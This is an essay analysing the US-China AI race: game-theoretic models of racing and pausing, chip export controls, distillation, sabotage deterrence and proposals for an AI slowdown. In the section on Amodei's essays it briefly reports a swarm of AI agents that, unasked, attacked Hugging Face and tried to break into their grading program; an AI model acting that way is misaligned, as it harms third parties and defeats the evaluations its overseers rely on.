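Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, so their table doesn't show the effect of a lead. But in a longer version of their game, which shows the effect of AGI getting nearer, the countries choose again each round until somebody develops it. Suppose c is 1, progress before AGI brings no benefit, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. A country then gains by breaking the restraint only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving in that round. If the chance is 10%, a country that breaks it can expect 5.2 instead of 6. Restraint that would fail if the countries chose only once can therefore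 last for years, provided that each can tell when the other accelerates, and then collapse when AGI is close.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In the RAND game, a more expensive disaster favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a different conclusion, that the size of the disaster has no effect on when a side deploys. Let V be the value of an AGI that works, π the chance that it works safely, D the cost of a disaster to each side and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

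- deploying first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- coming second: −(1 − π) × D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a side deploys first or comes second, so it doesn't affect the choice, and each side wants to deploy first whenever π × V is greater than I. Suppose V is 6, π is 0.5, D is 10 and I is 1. Deploying first is then worth −3, compared with −5 for coming second, so both sides deploy even though they expect a loss.

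With these figures, a side deploys once V exceeds 2 but can expect to gain only if V exceeds 12. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles to 20, the region extends from 2 to 22.

A developer that trusts itself more than it trusts its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it gives itself a 50% chance of success and its rival 40%, going first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 0.1 × D, or 1 when D is 10. This covers the whole cost of deploying, so it would go first even if AGI were worth almost nothing to it. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the stronger this motive becomes. The paper attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

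The cancellation depends on the paper's assumption that the rival will deploy if the leader does not, which fits the race already under way that it describes. If the rival might also wait, in which case both sides get 0, the size of the disaster matters again, much as it does in RAND's table. With D at 10, waiting is better than deploying if the chance that the rival also waits is above 40%. With D at 20, a chance above 20% is enough.

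The formulas put both sides in the same position, but the paper also discusses an unequal race. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deploying can wait until its own system is safe enough to be worth deploying. But if the laggard can also see that the leader is close to deploying, fear may lead it to release an unsafe system first.

### When a pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the lead directly in its model. Two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses moves more slowly but avoids that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Coming second to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage.

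Let q be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part, the paper's formulas become

- pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least 5.18 × q − 1
- pause even if the rival races if C is at least 19.7 × q − 1

As a lead shrinks, the leader's q rises, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The laggard's q falls, so it becomes more willing to pause. The table shows how these changes combine.

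| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader has an 88% chance | Leader has a 73% chance | Rivals are level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 3 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 5 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

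Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption (both race), Subversion (only the laggard races), Trust (both pause or both race, depending on what each expects) and Safe Harmony (both pause). If C is 5, a mutual pause that was secure while the leader was ahead depends on trust once the lead is gone. If C is 2, a leader that would have paused even while the laggard raced starts racing as the laggard gains on it, but a mutual pause becomes possible once they are level.

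A pause is also easier to sustain when there is less to gain from winning. If the state that comes second to a safe winner keeps 30% of the prize, level rivals can sustain a pause once C reaches about 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because racing then gives less of an advantage. When the paper's measure of that doubt doubles, level rivals both pause once C reaches about 2.2, instead of 8.9.

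The leader gives up less in this model than the word "pause" suggests. One side still wins, safely, and a leader with an 88% chance of winning keeps that chance if both pause. The laggard has to accept a 12% chance, so it must fear catastrophe much more than the leader does before it will join.

Roussel and colleagues think that such fear is growing. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. Much of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and a government can found an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times as bad as victory would be good. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but it is very weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh losing control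 against losing the race.

### What the models leave out

All of these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments also play domestic games, such as trying to win the next election. Competition between a country's own companies is a bigger problem for this assumption. If the two best American companies are a few weeks apart, an American lead of several months over China will not make either more careful, because each has to protect its margin over its nearest rival.

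The models also assume that the race ends once somebody wins a single prize. In practice, a follower may build its own system later, perhaps more cheaply by learning from the leader. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility and note that China may care more about putting AI to use than about building the best model. Either would make second place more attractive and so weaken the case for racing.

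Most of the models also assume that both sides see the payoffs the same way. If one country in RAND's game thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will accelerate too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1. The less worried country can therefore start a race that the other would rather avoid, so a leader gains little from its own fear of catastrophe unless its rival shares it.

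Except for the deals that Stafford and Trager examine, none of the models lets the sides offer concessions in return for peace, as Fearon's states do. Most also hold the lead fixed while the players choose, but a leader that expects its lead to shrink has to decide when to use it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with an enmity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.6 can keep safety as high as 0.75. If it expects the margin to fall to 0.2 next year, the highest level it can keep will fall to 0.25. Finishing this year would therefore be safer, unless another year of research would make its system safe enough to make up for the smaller margin. *Safety Not Guaranteed* comes closest to modeling that choice because knowledge grows over time in its model, but nobody has measured how quickly safety research makes up for a shrinking lead.

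## Widening an AI lead, and how a rival may respond

In some models of the AI race, a leader can take full precautions only while its lead is large. If these models are right, a leader that fears a rival will catch up could make itself safer by widening its lead. A 2024 essay and Anthropic's 2026 paper both recommend that the United States widen its lead.

### The case for a wider lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* in 2024, when he expected AGI to arrive around 2027. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in that war, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

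Aschenbrenner's argument about safety doesn't depend on winning a war. AI might improve so fast that a developer had to stop for six months to make sure it could still control its systems. That pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would run out before the pause ended. He called this the ability to "cash in" part of the lead. He doubted that a treaty could give evenly matched rivals the same time to pause, because whichever side broke it might reach superintelligence first and win outright. In his view, arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain dominance by cheating.

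Anthropic gives similar advice in *2028*. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. China would then not have the abilities that American models gained in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use the time to set rules and repair their defences. Anthropic's example is its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before the weaknesses were fixed. Anthropic urges quick action because AI increasingly helps to build new models, so an advantage in computing power may soon matter more.

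Both authors have money at stake. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI, and restrictions on Chinese developers would help Anthropic win customers and buy scarce chips. They may still be right, but their financial interests are a reason to look for other evidence that the measures they recommend would work.

A lead also improves safety only if its holder uses it to work on safety. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that the holder would, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", but they think it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

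### Chips and the machines that make them

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make enough chips, even if they gave only a third to a half of Nvidia's performance per dollar. He expected power generation and construction to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and China is good at both. He therefore worried most about Chinese spies stealing American algorithms.

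Anthropic thinks chips matter more than electricity. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, its head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He agreed with Aschenbrenner about electricity. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, but an AI developer can make little use of that power without chips.

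The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, which limits what Chinese developers can buy now. It and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment, which limits what Chinese factories can produce in later years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Anthropic wants to extend the equipment controls to more of the older machines and to the servicing that keeps them running.

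The best evidence that the controls hurt is that Chinese companies work hard to get around them. Few would do so if Chinese chips were as good and plentiful as American ones. Some leading Chinese AI companies have trained models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and others have reportedly used smuggled chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies name a shortage of computing power as a main constraint.

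Estimates of the size of the advantage vary widely. Chhabra said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many, which together imply a 400-fold advantage in new computing power. The comparison of Nvidia and Huawei that Anthropic cited five months later implies an advantage of about 25-fold for 2026. Another study Anthropic cites gives the United States 11 times China's computing power if Washington tightens its controls. These estimates measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. But the largest is a poor guide to how far Chinese models will fall behind, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the shortage. Chhabra rightly asked where the competition would stand without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

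The controls have also had gaps from the start. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the policy from a Washington think tank, the first rules underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. They also relied too much on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could understate or let customers adjust after the sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at about 14. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

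### What happened when Washington allowed sales

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers. President Trump partly accepted this argument, and in December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its newest, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January: shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

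In July, an American official told Congress that only a very small number of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was partly because Beijing restricted imports to make companies use Chinese processors. In August, it began to let in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

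By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to late October. At $25,000 each, about what the older H100 cost in 2024, that would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so either most of the waiting chips were not part of those sales or one of the figures is wrong.

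This experience weakens the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers, since Beijing kept most of the chips out after Washington allowed the sales. Defenders of Huang's view can reply that Beijing had learned from years of American controls not to rely on Nvidia. That may well be true, but it is more an argument against having started the controls in 2022 than for lifting them now. If China is determined to replace American chips, selling to it would give Chinese developers more computing power in the meantime without preserving much of the market.

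### Closing the rental market

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips as sales to China fell. Many of the new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, and some of the chips probably went on to China.

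The American government moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says that the rule is meant to prevent companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives its main terms:

- suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power
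- data centres that already provide that much must get a licence within 90 days, which means by mid-February 2027
- chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless they are for a company with its headquarters in the United States

The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a job between connected sites. The rule also covers computing power used to train models that are then supplied to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

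The rule could affect Chinese developers more than the H200 policy did. Before it, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. If the United States cut off both sources, China would lose about 40% of the expected total, and the American advantage would grow by about two-thirds. The actual effect will be smaller, because enforcement will be imperfect and Chinese companies will replace some of what they lose with domestic chips.

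The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had advised that selling computing power as a service was outside its rules, because the seller does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought it needed authority from Congress. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

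*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports differing estimates of the rule's cost. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, while Nvidia said it would lose nothing because it already has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. If Nvidia is right, the United States can restrict sales at little cost while chips are scarce, and some of the chips will go to American AI companies instead. The cost would rise if supply caught up with demand.

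The day after the announcement, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while shares in SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%. Investors seem to have expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI now and help Chinese chipmaking later. The main drawback of the controls is that they guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, and the share prices fit this, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

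### Distillation, theft and exports

Limits on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, are meant to stop a follower from catching up by copying. Anthropic says that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for this purpose. A company can respond by checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns of use and blocking accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any company with majority Chinese ownership from its services, wherever the company operates. Anthropic wants American developers to share information about distillation attacks and Congress to make clear that they are illegal, which suggests that the present law is uncertain.

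Nobody outside the companies has shown how much these limits slow China. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut, and an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door". Both support the claim that Chinese developers use distillation, but neither shows how far behind they would be without it. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models are close behind, effective limits should lengthen their lag within a generation or two of models. If the lag stays the same, Chinese developers' own research probably explains more of their progress. Stricter checks will also put off some honest customers, and a developer that delays its best models to protect them will lose sales.

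Laboratory security is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights or training methods. Aschenbrenner thought it was the most urgent measure. He argued that the key ideas behind a new model could be explained in an hour's call, and that Chinese engineers already had the practical skill to use them. He expected that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms would be equivalent to having ten or even a hundred times more computing power, so a few stolen secrets could cancel the effect of years of export controls. His reasoning is sound if the secrets can be explained that briefly, but he gave little evidence of how much spies had already taken. The November rule also repealed an export control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

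Strict security has drawbacks too. It slows research because fewer people can discuss each other's work, and it may drive away foreign researchers. Chhabra told the Senate that the United States benefits enormously from such researchers, including many Chinese nationals. Rendall and his co-authors add that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Some writers they cite think espionage would make any lead short-lived, in which case a follower has less reason to panic. But if strict security stops a follower from seeing or copying the leader's work, the follower may fear the worst.

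The fourth measure is to sell American AI abroad. The US government wants other countries to use the "American AI stack", which means American models running on American chips in American data centres. Switching suppliers is expensive once a government or company has built its systems around one, so early customers could stay. Anthropic also expects such sales to bring in partners who would help write the rules, though there is little evidence for this. Chhabra also warned against selling American chips to Chinese-run data centres in other countries, since China could then offer its own models on them.

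Export promotion conflicts with export control when the customer is a country that Washington distrusts. A Malaysian company now needs a licence to buy advanced chips for use in Malaysia, while an American company building there does not if it meets the reporting rules. This favours American technology in the short run, but it also gives governments in the region a reason to want a second supplier, and Huawei wants to supply them.

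### China's answers short of force

When the United States announced the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China's strongest means of retaliation is probably its control of critical minerals. The two governments had a tacit understanding that China would keep supplying these minerals while the United States held off new technology restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until 10 January 2027 and its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 2027.

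China's leverage over rare earths is also eroding. President Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months. He may have been too optimistic, but if Chinese officials believe him, they have a reason to use their advantage before it disappears. Each country is restricting something the other is trying to learn to make.

China could also respond to a widening gap by protecting its nuclear forces against a disarming strike guided by AI. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such a strike, even if superintelligence directed it. But Rendall and his co-authors point out that even an unfounded fear of such a strike could make a state quicker to fire in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might let machines make part of the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was designed to do if an attack killed the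 country's leaders.

AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, partly because a secret cyberattack may already have disabled weapons that their owner is relying on. Rendall and his co-authors warn that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If a lead looks about to become permanent, the follower has a motive to attack before that happens. Aschenbrenner predicted a strong incentive to disable a rival's data centres before the rival could turn superintelligence into missile defences or swarms of drones. His solution was to offer China a settlement once the United States was clearly going to win, but that is also when China would have most reason to attack. The settlement would have to be generous and believable, and he said little about how a dominant United States could guarantee it. Rendall and his co-authors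 think he assumed too easily that China would let the United States get that far.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids aggressively for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which could mean anything from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. If every great power expects this, none should think it worth trying to dominate the others. They argued that this deterrent already existed, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke a response and by building data centres away from cities.

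MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act on a forecast, before its rival has done any harm. Critiques published in 2025 include *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr; *Refining MAIM* by David Abecassis; and *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. The main objections concern unclear thresholds, dispersed computing and escalation.

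It is hard to say what should count as a bid for dominance, because a project meant to dominate the world would use much the same chips and software as one that helps companies write code. Beijing might see such a bid in Anthropic's preferred future, in which the American lead is "commanding and expanding". If states set the threshold for a bid too low, they will attack ordinary commercial projects, but if they set it too high, AI may be improving itself too quickly for anyone to respond in time. Deterrence also fails if the leader doesn't know what it must not do, or expects an attack whatever it does.

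Dispersed computing makes sabotage less effective. A developer can train a model across several sites and keep copies of its weights in many places, so destroying one data centre may only delay it. Better algorithms may also weaken sabotage by making large data centres less necessary. If an attack delays a leader by six months, a leader that was 18 months ahead is still a year ahead, but a follower that was only three months behind could move in front. So sabotage works best in a close race, although a large lead would alarm the follower more and give it more need for sabotage.

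Escalation is the most serious objection to MAIM. A covert attack might look like an unexplained fault, but the victim might discover who was responsible and retaliate. A state might also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. Bombing a data centre would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence is also dangerous but has worked so far, and that governments may consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. The second point is a good reason for the two governments to discuss what each would not tolerate, but a much weaker reason to rely on sabotage to keep the peace.

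### How likely is an attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the danger in a 2025 RAND working paper, *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence*. Rendall and his co-authors cite it to support their doubt that either country would start a war over an activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule out an attack. They think a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

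A rough calculation supports both parts of this judgement. Suppose a follower thinks permanent subordination would be as bad as nuclear war, and that an attack would prevent it half the time. Let p be the chance that the leader's project would otherwise make it dominant for good, and r the chance that the attack would cause a nuclear war. Attacking is worthwhile only if

r < 0.5 × p

If p is 2%, the follower would have to believe that the risk of nuclear war is below 1% before attacking, which would be a reckless assumption about an open attack on the United States or China. If p is 60%, it might attack even at a risk of 29%. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction will put p close to zero, but clear evidence of an AI improving itself could change their minds within weeks. Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a nuclear war, so it is the more likely form of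 attack at any value of p.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also questions whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. It finds little sign of this in China's public statements or actions, and notes that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies. It takes the H200 sales as a sign that Washington had not consistently been racing either. If this is right, an American attempt to secure a permanent lead could start a race between the two countries.

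AI competition could most easily turn into war over Taiwan. The island's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American companies design, and China claims the island as its own. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960. China could cut off the leader's supply of new chips by blockading or invading Taiwan, without striking American territory, although the United States might fight to defend the island.

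Export controls slow the growth of Chinese power, which may make Beijing less confident of winning a war over Taiwan. But they also reduce what China would lose if fighting destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, because China can no longer legally buy their best chips. New factories in the United States would eventually make the American lead less vulnerable to such a war. But until they can replace most of Taiwan's output, China would have more to gain by acting early.

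## Restraint by the leading AI state: pacing and agreements

A leader that keeps widening its lead may frighten its rival into acting early. It could instead limit its own progress, either alone or in exchange for limits on others. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the American government. According to a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), they wanted the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This would make it possible to slow down later without committing anyone to slow down now.

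### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

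Amodei thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models show much more about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer.

His plan has three steps:

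- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside specialists, such as the testing group METR, the access an employee would have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some bank supervisors already work inside banks in this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
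- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps don't have to come in that order. Anthropic took the first one alone, and Amodei considers it the key to checking any later promise to slow down.

In the second part, from November, Amodei proposed turning the plan into law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

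### Can a lead pay for a slowdown?

Amodei wants the United States both to slow down and to stay ahead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that his September essay urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he admits the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

A rough calculation shows how tight that limit is. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, which is Epoch AI's figure for the average lead since 2023, and that both countries normally advance at the same speed. Suppose also that American developers take two or three years to make one year's progress, to gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The table shows which country would be ahead at the end, and by how many months of progress at today's speed.

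| China's speed compared with today | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | China by 5 months | China by 17 months |
| 80% | About level | China by 10 months |
| 60% | United States by 5 months | China by 3 months |
| 40% | United States by 9 months | United States by 5 months |

The United States would have to slow China's AI progress by more than a fifth to gain one extra year and still be ahead, and by almost half to gain two. The two parts of Amodei's plan are therefore compatible, because the controls on China would allow the United States to slow down and keep its lead. But those controls would have to slow China much more than they do now.

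It is hard to know how much American restrictions slow Chinese AI developers. Chhabra cites a statement by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. The November rule on rented data centres will probably add to their burden, but nobody has shown how much it would slow them.

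The table may also exaggerate the danger, because it assumes that China would advance just as quickly if American developers slowed down. Followers advance partly by copying, and a slower leader gives them less to copy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially in the ability to advance the frontier. If he is right, China might catch up and then struggle to move ahead, at least until its models could do much of the research themselves.

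Some forms of restraint would shorten the lead much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that outside safety audits and checks on the location of chips would add a burden of perhaps 1%. If that meant 1% slower progress, two years of it would shorten the United States' lead by about a week. The essay also points out that most people who want to pause AI altogether want a mutual pause, with China bound by treaty.

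### Refusals in Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

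Trump's objection is strong against a slowdown by democracies alone, since China could use the time to catch up, but much weaker against one that binds China too. The objection is also in tension with his own policy. NDTV notes that he and Amodei agree on the need to keep China from catching up, but Trump has been more willing than Amodei to sell it chips.

Some in Washington want more restraint than Amodei does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The Republicans' losses in the November elections may give such views more weight in Congress, but Trump could veto any bill that resulted.

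Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. The second question is harder for Amodei to answer, because his case for slowing down rests on the danger of losing control.

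Chinese state media have treated the plan as containment. Besides its charge of hegemony, the Global Times complained of "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto). China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published before the Shenzhen summit, criticized Washington for calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. These articles show what the Chinese state wants readers to hear, which may differ from how its officials would respond to a serious offer.

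Senior Chinese researchers have also objected, but on narrower grounds. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports on a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Yet Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits, and Gong wants the law to require companies to report incidents. Gao's exception overlaps with Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, so a narrow agreement may be easier to reach than a general slowdown.

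Amodei's language could hinder even that. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that Amodei calls China a "grave danger" while hoping it will negotiate. He cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. The study did not examine political leaders, who may care more about the terms on offer.

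### From a hotline to a ban

Agreements with China could vary greatly in how much they require of each side. The table lists four possibilities from easiest to hardest.

| Agreement | What each side accepts | What the other needs to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Telling the other side when a system fails dangerously | Very little | Agreed in principle |
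| Shared practice on testing | Testing models for agreed dangers before release | Methods and results | On the American agenda for talks |
| A speed limit | Restricting how far AI can build its own successors | Work inside laboratories | Proposed by Amodei |
| A long ban on superintelligence | Stopping large training runs and some research | Chips, data centres and researchers | Draft treaty by private researchers |

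Warnings and tests don't change the competitors' ranking and require the leader to give up little. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, recommends that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Limiting the pace of AI development would require both sides to give up more. It would also tend to preserve the American lead, which gives China a reason to ask for something in return.

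The most ambitious proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would postpone superintelligence until developers can build it safely, potentially for decades. It includes draft treaty text and stages leading up to the full agreement. Its supporters accept that the United States would lose its technological advantage, that inspections might expose secrets and that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, but they think racing would be worse. Anyone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% will probably think these losses are too great.

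### Whether to bargain from a large lead

IFP recommends extending the American lead over China before seeking limits. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the same proposals, argues that a larger lead would leave more time to manage the risks and increase American leverage. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead if they are to shape the rules.

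Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

Each view has some historical support. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb, and put off missile talks until it was close to parity. But a leader also has to be willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes it easier for him to approve discussions with China. Chan still considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

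A large lead thus makes the leader more comfortable with an agreement and the follower more suspicious of it. The leader can overcome that suspicion only by offering to give up some of what it could otherwise do. This is a weakness in Amodei's third step, because if the United States keeps its export controls whether or not China signs, the controls give China no reason to sign.

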